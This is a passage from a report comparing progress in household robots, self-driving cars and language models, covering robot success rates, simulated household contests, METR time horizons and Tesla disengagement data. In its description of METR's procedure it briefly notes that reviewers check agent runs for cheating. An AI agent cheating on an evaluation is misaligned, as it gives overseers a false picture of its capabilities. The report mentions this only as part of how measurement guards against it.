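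Because of the third step, a set of videos can suggest more transfer than there is. When a company shows "the same model" opening a lock, spreading peanut butter and washing a pan, each video may show a separate copy of the model, fine-tuned on hundreds of attempts with that very lock or pan, rather than one robot that can do all three. The videos then show that the model is easy to teach, which is valuable, but not that it could open a different lock. Rivière and Denain noticed that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

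### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

The review that Rivière and Denain published in February 2026 tried to separate dependable skills from good videos. They ran no robots themselves. They chose 14 tasks with economic value and enough public evidence, looked for the best robot of any shape on each, and judged its reliability, speed, cost and transfer. Robots that followed a script or had a person steering them did not count. Each task then went into one of five stages:

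| Stage | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
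| Pilot deployment | Robots do it in the real world within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do it commercially and meet the required quality | Picking varied items in a warehouse, underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had.

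The ratings depend partly on how the review defined each task. The cooking task required learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had tried, while a robot doing laundry could take ten times as long as a person. With an easier definition, cooking might have been rated one stage higher. The evidence also came largely from companies, which choose what to publish.

Among the household tasks, only tidying and laundry had real evidence of transfer. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes, and the model tidied unfamiliar homes nearly as well as one trained on data from those homes. A later version, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home.

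### Success rates from picking to peanut butter

The success rates that Rivière and Denain collected fall steeply as the work gets more varied or more delicate:

| Task | Success rate | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Over 99% | Thousands of kinds of object, in a workplace built around the robot |
| Napkin folding (DYNA) | 99.4% over 24 hours | Very little |
| T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | Size and fabric |
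| Harder clothes such as jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | Size, stiffness and shape |
| Robot Olympics (Physical Intelligence) | About 52% | A different delicate task each time, mostly with under 9 hours of training data |

The differences are clearer in the failure rates than in the success rates. The robot folding T-shirts failed about 8 times as often as the one folding napkins, and the robot folding jeans failed about 40 times as often. In a load of 15 T-shirts and 5 pairs of jeans, about two items would be badly folded, which a family might accept but a commercial laundry would not.

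These numbers come from companies that define success differently. The warehouse figure is based on interviews with roboticists, and Physical Intelligence said it had not tried to maximize its success rate on the Olympics tasks. A difference of a few percentage points between two rows would mean little, but the gap between 99% and 52% is far too large for differing definitions to explain.

Warehouse picking also shows that transfer to new objects can already be very reliable. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles books, bottles and bags of sweets. But it does one simple thing with each item, in one place, and calls a person when it can't handle one.

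### Why navigation forgives errors that grasping doesn't

Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Driving has similarly wide margins. A car two metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, while a gripper that opens 10 centimetres has one centimetre to spare on each side of a glass 8 centimetres wide.

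Errors are also easier to undo in navigation. If a delivery robot drifts left, it can detect the drift from its next sensor reading and steer back, and the pavement hasn't changed. If a robot's finger touches the glass too early, the glass may tip, roll or break, leaving the robot in a situation that may never have appeared in its training. The robot also has to control how hard it squeezes, which a robot that touches only the ground can mostly ignore.

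This tolerance covers position, not judgement. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes knew where they were to within centimetres.

### How errors add up over a chore

Most chores have many steps, and a robot has to get through all of them. Suppose that clearing a table takes ten steps and the robot succeeds at each with a probability of 95%. If errors are independent and it can't repair them, the chance of finishing is

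0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would therefore fail at about four tables in ten, if each table takes ten steps. It would complete a 20-step chore only 36% of the time. To finish ten steps 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.9% of the time.

Recovery changes this a great deal. Let p be the chance of success at a step, and r the share of failures that the robot notices and can still put right by trying once more. The chance of getting through the step becomes p + (1 − p) × r × p. With p at 95%:

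| Failures the robot can retry | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.4% | 77% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

The robot is no better at grasping the fork in the last row than in the first. It has only learned to notice when the fork is still on the table and try again.

Real failures are not independent, so results can be worse or better than independence would predict. A plate that slipped because it was greasy will probably slip again. If each second try has only a 50% chance of working, retrying every failure gives a 78% success rate over ten steps rather than 98%. But if failures are concentrated in a few badly lit kitchens, more than 60% of the runs elsewhere will go perfectly.

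Steps also differ in difficulty. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), a report on the entry that won a simulated household contest that year, found that the tasks its robot never completed usually contained one tricky step. If a robot succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine steps and 20% of the time on a tenth, it completes the whole task about 18% of the time, and perfecting the nine easy steps would raise that only to 20%.

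Training a robot to recover is hard because the people who record demonstrations seldom make mistakes. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 edition of the same contest. A single failed grasp ended many of its runs, and the demonstrations contained almost no recoveries. When the team generated examples of recovery for one task, turning on a radio, success rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. Human corrections on a second task gave an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. With longer training, the main model closed most of the gap without this help.

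### Simulated households

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics contest, produced one of the most quoted numbers about household robots. In the contest, a simulated robot with wheels and two arms has to complete chores in simulated homes, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A run counts as a full success only if every goal condition holds at the end.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* contrasted an 89.4% success rate on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 12% on "real" household tasks. The 12% matches the best entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated competition whose *Challenge Leaderboard* lists a success rate of 12.4%. So both numbers come from simulators, and the comparison is between easier and harder tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) then presented the result as one about humanoids, although the simulated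 robot has wheels.

The number is also out of date. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, report the official results for 2026:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit, compared with human demonstrations | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Winner's full-task success | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Winner's score with partial credit | 0.26 | 0.68 |

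The improvement did not come from the new tasks. In their own tests, He and colleagues, who came second, succeeded 38% of the time on the 50 tasks from 2025, about three times the rate of the previous year's winner, with less time allowed.

Compounding across steps makes the jump look larger than the change in skill. If every task had ten equally hard steps, a full-task success rate of 12.4% would correspond to 81% success on each step, and 48.2% would correspond to 93%. Reaching 99% on each step would raise full-task success to about 90%. Scores on long chores can therefore stay low for years and then climb quickly, even if the underlying skill improves steadily.

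BEHAVIOR mostly tests the lower grades of transfer. The robot meets new arrangements of objects, but every task comes with 200 human demonstrations. The best entries also specialised heavily. The general model in He et al. succeeded 21% of the time, and adding 17 adapters, each trained for a group of five or six tasks, raised this to 27%. Further adapters for picking, placing, opening and closing, along with better execution, raised the official result to 41%.

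The same team calculated that it would have scored 79.5%, nearly double its actual score, if it had kept the best result for each test from all its past runs, including runs with different versions of the system. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules forbid submitting results assembled this way, but companies are free to choose their videos the same way.

Results on the public test set can also overstate a system's ability. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a score of 45.4% on the public set for a system called A²-MEAS. An entry using a method of the same name scored 32.0% on the hidden tests, though it may have been a different version.

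Language models without any robot-specific training are a newer way to control the robot. Larchenko and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra practise on 27 tasks, with access to the human demonstrations, and then put it in control on 14 tasks. Astra averaged 0.64 with partial credit, compared with 0.11 for the team's own model. When it moved from practice to an unfamiliar layout, 8 of 17 first attempts succeeded. This is fairly good evidence that general reasoning can replace some task-specific training, but the comparison favours Astra, because the team chose the 14 tasks for its own model's weakness on them and, in some cases, because Astra had already done better in trials. Anthropic found something similar when language models supervised a robot model. The supervision helped with tasks that the robot model could not do alone and made it slightly worse at the others.

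Other simulated tests from autumn 2026 gave very different results. Larchenko (2026), in *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*, reports winning the RoboEval Challenge with 99.3%, after training specifically for its tasks. In *HandsOn* (2026), a test of dexterity, the best of ten models opened a latched door 76% of the time, but none connected a charger to its cable more than 1% of the time. A simulated success rate is weak evidence about robots in general unless we know what the tasks were and how much the model trained on them.

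### What simulation leaves out

*X2Real* (2026) notes that tests on physical robots automatically include sensor noise, the behaviour of objects in contact, control delays and the quirks of particular hardware. A simulator has to model each of these, and any error can make a task easier or harder than it really is.

In Astra's runs, the simulated world stood still while the model was thinking, and a typical run took about 17 times as long as the simulated events. Onions in a real pan would have burned during these pauses. Astra also measured distances with simulated depth cameras whose worst error was about a thousandth of a millimetre, while real depth cameras are commonly off by a millimetre or more. When it had earlier estimated positions from ordinary images, it missed grasps by centimetres.

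Independent tests on real robots avoid these problems but are small and expensive. The main ones are *RoboArena* (2025), *RoboChallenge* (2025) and *RoboDojo* (2026), which combines real and simulated tests. In RoboArena, evaluators at different sites compare two models without knowing which is which and record which did better. This produces a fair ranking but not a success rate, so a model that fails most of the time can still come first. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams tried to game RoboArena by volunteering as evaluators and then often leaving their assigned comparisons unfinished.

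No independent test on real robots yet includes chores as long and varied as BEHAVIOR's. The jump from 12% to 48% is therefore strong evidence that the software improved greatly in a year, but only moderate evidence that robots in real kitchens did.

### Robot models since February 2026

The strongest new evidence of transfer comes from π0.7, a model Physical Intelligence released in April. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this one model, without fine-tuning for each task, matched earlier specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. Success was often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

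In one test, the model folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had recorded laundry folding only on smaller, lighter robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded shirts with them before. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas the operators in its training data had often tilted the gripper.

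Its attempts to use an air fryer are harder to interpret. Told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot did just part of the job, according to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. According to a press report reposted by BusinessGhana, one of the researchers said that an early version of the experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that half an hour of rewording the instructions raised this to 95%. The model could evidently already make the necessary movements. But the rewording fitted the instructions to this test, so the 95% doesn't show how well the robot would do with an ordinary user and a new appliance.

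It is also hard to know what was new to the model. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from a public collection. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with so much training data, they can't say for certain which tasks are unseen.

In August, Generalist showed a model, GEN-1.5, that attempts a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead of the brush, it swept with the banana. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. According to Le Fil Robotique, SkildAI announced a model in September that learns a task from a single video. Both claims are striking, but neither account gives a success rate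 on the new tasks.

Commercial practice has changed less. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers with *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload their own recordings to fine-tune a model for their application. If the models could do most new jobs from an instruction alone, customers would have little reason to collect that data.

### Robots and humanoids in paid work

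Paid work is a harder test than a demonstration because the customer sees the failures. A laundry robot running π0.6 worked autonomously 92% of the time at a dry cleaner's, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, a person would have to help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. In a warehouse, the same model packed 165 items an hour. The warehouse robot's operator reported better success rates with each new model but still employed a remote intervention team.

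Those robots are not humanoids, which do much less paid work than their publicity suggests. The clearest case of paid work is Agility's Digit, which has moved more than 100,000 containers under contract for the logistics company GXO, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker* (2026). A person moving one container a minute could move 100,000 in about 1,700 hours, or roughly one working year. The Chinese battery maker CATL also uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. If that is accurate, the robots' dexterity is impressive, because the attached cables bend and sag.

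In both jobs, humanoids repeat one task in one workplace. This shows that they can be reliable enough to pay for, but it provides almost no evidence of transfer, because the customer doesn't need the skill to transfer.

### Is limited generalization the main bottleneck?

Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, called limited generalization the industry's biggest bottleneck. "When robots are given a new assignment, they need to be retrained," he said during the Beijing Games, as 相 (2026) reports in *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life*. His company sells robots that run and jump extremely well, so he has no obvious reason to play down what they can do. Rivière and Denain had reached much the same conclusion six months earlier.

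The shirt-folding result is the best evidence against his claim that every new task requires retraining. A robot folded shirts, a delicate job, without training on any recordings of that robot doing it, and did about as well as skilled operators do on their first try. The best models therefore no longer need retraining for every new short task. But the result comes from the company that built the model, and a success rate of 60% to 80% on new tasks is far below what paying customers accept, so they still fine-tune.

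BEHAVIOR points to a different weakness in Wang's view. Its robots had 200 demonstrations of every chore, so they hardly needed to generalize to new tasks, and the best of them still failed more than half the time. Even a robot that worked only in one familiar home would need to be much more reliable at long chores before most people would buy it.

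## Comparing driving and language models by time horizon

The best robots in the 2026 BEHAVIOR contest completed 48% of their chores, and a Tesla may go hundreds of miles before its driver has to step in. Neither number is easy to compare with a language model's score on programming tasks. The *time horizon* is an attempt at a common scale. It measures how long a task can be, in the time a human needs to do it, for an AI to complete it with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it for software in March 2025 and applied it to driving four months later. By that comparison, Tesla's driving system was improving several times more slowly than language models.

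### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for software:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. For example, training a simple image classifier takes about 45 minutes.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
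3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate at different task lengths.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the formula

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. An agent with a four-hour horizon would then complete about 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

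A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who have never seen the code before, so they are closer to a new employee's times than to an experienced one's.

### Software horizons in 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, used 228 tasks and gave these estimates:

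| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

The doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

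By May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon above 16 hours but gave no precise figure, because only five of the 228 tasks in its test were that long, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown 40-fold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 21 months earlier, which is one doubling about every four months. Results from the two sets of tasks therefore agree fairly well.

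The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such errors are quite possible for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set and had estimated the rest.

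Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. About three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were in the easier range. The more than five doublings since then were all above that range, so recent progress is more impressive than the same number of doublings before 2025.

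### What language models can do in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of computation that had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large grids of numbers. Proof-checking software can verify both proofs. The result cannot be placed on METR's scale because no human had ever completed the task.

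Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. For its November update, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

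Results are similar for ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Horizons are also much shorter for real work than for METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That implies a 50% horizon of two to three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. At 80% success, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that horizons estimated from METR's results were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives those internal figures as about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively.

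Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do. He is probably right that horizons are shorter on real tasks, since these are messier than METR's and depend on knowledge that outsiders lack. His claim that real-world horizons are also growing much more slowly is less certain, because employees tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve. That would hold down the measured success rate even if the agents were improving quickly.

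### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon measure to nine sets of published results. For most of them, METR had no new human timings, so it estimated task lengths from available data, such as the time allowed in a mathematics contest.

Time horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's supervised driving system, which the company calls Full Self-Driving (FSD), doubled only once every 20 months.

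Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold. If both trends were real and lasted, driving would quickly fall behind language models. But METR warned that individual results were noisy, and the driving result came from an entirely different method.

### Turning disengagements into a horizon

Nobody has a collection of driving tasks with human completion times, so METR used disengagements, the moments when a driver had to take over. Its data came from the FSD Community Tracker, a website where Tesla owners record them. METR discarded software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, then multiplied the mean time between disengagements by ln 2 (about 0.693).

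The last step follows from assuming a constant failure rate. If a car averages M minutes between disengagements, its chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/M). Setting that chance equal to a required success rate p gives

horizon at success rate p = M × ln(1 ÷ p)

For p = 50%, ln(1 ÷ p) is ln 2. Suppose a car averages 100 miles between disengagements in a city. At 30 miles per hour, that is 200 minutes, which gives these horizons:

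| Required success rate | Horizon | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 139 minutes | 69 miles |
| 80% | 45 minutes | 22 miles |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 1 mile |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 0.1 miles |

The car can drive for over two hours with even odds of needing no help, but only for about two minutes with 99% confidence.

The assumed speeds and the 50% threshold affect the length of the horizon but not its doubling time, because every horizon in the table doubles when the distance between disengagements doubles. The choice of threshold therefore matters for comparisons of horizon length, but it does not explain why METR found slower growth in driving.

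### When a 50% threshold makes sense

A 50% success rate can be very useful if failures do little harm and are easy to detect. If each attempt at a programming task has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. A programmer can then run tests and keep a version that works. Repeated attempts work even better for mathematical proofs, because a proof checker can reject a thousand bad proofs with almost no effort or harm.

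In practice, retries help less than this, as is also true for robots. METR found that, on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was 50%, five attempts at each task would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%.

A car can't undo a collision and try again. Even if only one ride in 10,000 contained a dangerous error, a service with 600,000 rides a week would have 60 such rides a week. To reach that standard on 15-minute rides at 30 miles per hour, a car would have to average 75,000 miles between dangerous errors. Its 50% horizon would then be about 1,730 hours, or 43 working weeks. A driverless taxi with a horizon of only one working week would be dangerous, although a software agent with that horizon is already valuable.

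METR could avoid the problem by publishing 99% horizons, but its tests can't measure them. METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is what the zero-failure rule gives for a failure rate of 1%. The share of tasks containing mistakes would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Very low failure rates are easier to measure in driving, because a large fleet encounters enough varied situations in ordinary use.

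### How far to trust the Tesla figures

Tesla does not publish disengagement data. The electric-car news site Electrek calls the volunteers' tracker "far from perfect" but the best data available, and notes that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has shared it.

The FSD Community Tracker counts a disengagement as critical if the driver took over for safety, such as to avoid an accident or to stop the car running a red light. Taking over because the car was in the wrong lane is non-critical. Volunteers classify their own disengagements, so cautious drivers make the software look worse, as they could in California's old disengagement reports. The most active contributors get weekly recognition, according to a July 2025 article in Fortune, so a few enthusiasts may supply much of the data.

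The choice of roads matters even more. In January, Fortune (2025) reported that the tracker showed 40 miles between critical disengagements in cities, up from 21 with earlier software. If the same software averaged 1,000 miles on highways, its overall average would be 77 miles with equal city and highway miles. If owners did 90% of their driving on highways, it would be 294 miles, almost four times as far. METR's equal weighting removes this distortion, but it can't correct for owners who turn the system off in heavy rain or before a junction they distrust.

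Estimates of miles per critical disengagement vary widely when the sample is small. Electrek reported about 40,000 tracked miles for version 13.2.9. At roughly 400 miles per critical disengagement, that is about 100 events, enough to estimate the average to within about 20%. New versions have far less data. If volunteers had driven a version for 9,300 miles with one critical disengagement, the 95% interval for the true average would run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles.

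METR tracked the best language model available at each date, but for driving it tracked only Tesla's driver-assistance system. It left out Waymo, which it said was probably far ahead of Tesla, because Waymo does not publish the necessary data. The driving result is therefore weak evidence about the best driving systems. Including Waymo would raise the time horizon but might not raise its growth rate, because Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has hardly changed since 2023.

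The horizon also depends heavily on whether a disengagement or a crash counts as a failure. If a stop for remote assistance counts as a failure, Waymo's California cars have a 50% horizon of about 4.6 hours at 30 miles per hour. If only an injury crash counts, Waymo's horizon is about 34,000 hours, or 17 working years, compared with about three working years for human drivers.

### Tesla's progress since the comparison

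Newer data suggest that Tesla's system has improved much faster than METR found. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog post from June 2026, extracted these averages from the tracker:

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All version 14 releases, to June 2026 | 1,950 |

Roth fitted a trend to these six points, with the most weight on the latest, and found a doubling time of 0.97 years. The last row may make the trend look faster than it is, because it pools every release of version 14 while the other rows each describe a single release. These include version 14.1, which briefly averaged 9,300 city miles among a small group of early users. Roth shows that the later drop from that peak, which some observers took for a serious decline in the software, came mostly from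 the small amount of early data.

The rate is even faster over a shorter period. In July 2025, Fortune put the figure for the latest version at about 340 miles. Reaching 1,051 miles by June 2026 would mean doubling about every seven months, and reaching 1,950 would mean doubling every four or five. Both rates are close to that of language models.

But progress came in jumps, with almost none between versions 11.4.4 and 12.6.4, so any estimate from a single year depends on whether that year includes a jump. The four-year record supports a doubling time of roughly 12 to 15 months. That is slower than METR's figure for software, but by much less than the 2025 comparison suggested.

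The forecast for Tesla depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. According to Roth, Waymo removed its safety drivers at about 30,000 city miles between disengagements, which he converts to 48,000 miles on all roads. That is 25 times the latest Tesla figure, or between four and five doublings. Tesla would get there around 2031 at Roth's rate, in early 2034 at METR's, and in 2028 or 2029 at the rate of the past year.

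The crash data Roth uses can't show whether that would be safe enough. Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles of supervised driving, so Roth calculates about 2,700 critical disengagements for each major crash. But a person was at the wheel, so the ratio doesn't show how many of the 2,700 would have ended in a crash if nobody had intervened.

Converting the newer figures to time horizons shows a deeper problem with the scale, because Tesla's driver aid comes out either roughly level with the best language models or dozens of times better, depending on the comparison. At METR's assumed speeds and the tracker's mix of roads, 1,051 to 1,950 miles converts to a 50% horizon of about 20 to 36 hours, not far from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week. At 80% success, Tesla's horizon is 6 to 12 hours, compared with 16 minutes for language models on real research work inside OpenAI.

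Neither conclusion makes much sense, because a long drive is not a long task as METR defines it. METR says that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share the work. Similarly, an eight-hour drive is close to eight one-hour drives. The last hour is no harder than the first and barely depends on it, whereas the last hour of a programming project depends on the work before it. So a longer software horizon means the AI can do harder work, while a longer driving horizon means it makes fewer mistakes at the same work.

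### Household robots on the same scale

Household chores fit METR's definition better than driving because later steps in a chore depend on earlier ones. METR's comparison included RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and used the length of the demonstration recordings as the time a human would take.

The BEHAVIOR results allow a rough estimate for longer chores. On the 50 tasks from 2025, success rose from 12.4% for that year's winner to 38% for the runner-up in 2026. When METR has only overall scores, it assumes that β is 0.6, as for software. If all the chores were about equally long, the same assumption gives

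(ln(0.38 ÷ 0.62) − ln(0.124 ÷ 0.876)) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.4 doublings

in a year, or one about every five months. That is within the range METR found for software and reasoning.

The estimate is weak evidence of a trend because it rests on two simulated contests and a borrowed value of β. If success fell twice as steeply with length, the doubling time would be about ten months. But it is still a good reason not to treat Tesla's doubling time of 20 months as the pace of embodied AI in general.

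### Other yardsticks

Several other measures avoid the time horizon altogether, and they don't agree on which field is ahead:

| Yardstick | Driving | Language models | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance relative to humans | Far fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Waymo) | Below an employee's standard on Epoch AI's tasks, but able to prove theorems that no human had proved | Driving in routine work, language models in their best results |
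| Cost per task | Unpublished | Varies enormously | Unclear |
| Share of work done | About 1 in 15,000 miles driven in the US (Waymo) | 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | Language models |
| Reliability at a fixed task | High and improving | Lower but improving faster | Depends on level or rate |

Self-driving cars look better than language models when each is compared with humans, partly because driving is a single job with a clear standard. A Waymo has to drive better than an average person. An office job includes dozens of tasks, and a language model that does most of them very well may still fall short on the few that matter to the employer.

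For cost, the useful quantity is the cost of a successful result, including the cost of checking:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an agent costs $5 per attempt at a two-hour programming task, an engineer spends $15 worth of time checking each attempt, and half the attempts work. Each success then costs $40, compared with $120 for an engineer to do the task at $60 an hour. If checking took as long as doing the task, each success would cost $250 and the agent would not be worth using. Heavy use is expensive in any case. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up coding-agent bills of $23,000 a day, or more than $5 million over 250 working days. Waymo doesn't disclose what a ride costs it, so nobody outside the company can rank the two fields on cost.

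Language models are far ahead of self-driving cars when measured by the share of work done, but the result depends on what counts as the total. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars drive only about 200 million of them, mostly because Waymo serves parts of only about 15 metropolitan areas. The OpenAI percentage covers research tasks in a company that builds the agents and has strong reasons to use them. A fair comparison would count Waymo only where it operates, or count language models across all office work.

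Reliability at a fixed task is the closest match to what customers pay for. On METR's curve, each doubling of the horizon cuts the odds of failure on a given software task by a factor of about 1.8. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, those odds halve about every four months. Tesla's critical disengagements per mile have halved about once a year.

That calculation probably makes language models look better than they are. It assumes that success improves smoothly on every task, but GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, and Rabanser and colleagues found that software agents' reliability had improved much less than their capability. Driving is clearly ahead in its current level of reliability. Even Tesla's driver aid drives more than 99.9% of its miles without a critical disengagement, while OpenAI's agents fail one in five real research tasks that are about 16 minutes long. However, a mile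 of driving takes only a minute or two and involves far fewer decisions than a research task.

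## Why physical tasks may improve more slowly

The time horizons of software agents have doubled about every four months, while the distance Tesla's driver-assistance system travels between critical disengagements has taken about a year to double. The proposed explanations for such gaps lead to different forecasts. If robots mainly lack data, it can be collected with money and working fleets, but if they lack a sense of touch, someone has to invent better hands first.

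### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has refined the parts of the brain that do it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it and a machine has less to match. People misjudge how hard seeing and moving are because they do both without conscious effort.

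If this is right, machines should master the oldest skills last. The record fits that prediction only loosely. As predicted, language models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while robots still struggle to clean a kitchen. But running is far older than using tools, and in 2026 humanoids outran the human record holders at an event where most teams did not trust their robots to do simulated jobs alone. Vision is also much older than language, yet software learned to label photographs well before it could write a coherent essay.

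The main objection to the paradox is that it explains results after the fact. Whenever a machine masters an old skill, a defender can reclassify the skill as narrow, for example by pointing out that sprinting on a flat track is a tiny part of what evolution produced. Nobody has a way to score a task's evolutionary difficulty before a machine attempts it, so the paradox is a poor guide to which physical task robots will master next. It is more useful as a warning that a task being easy for people is weak evidence that it will be easy for robots.

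### The data gap

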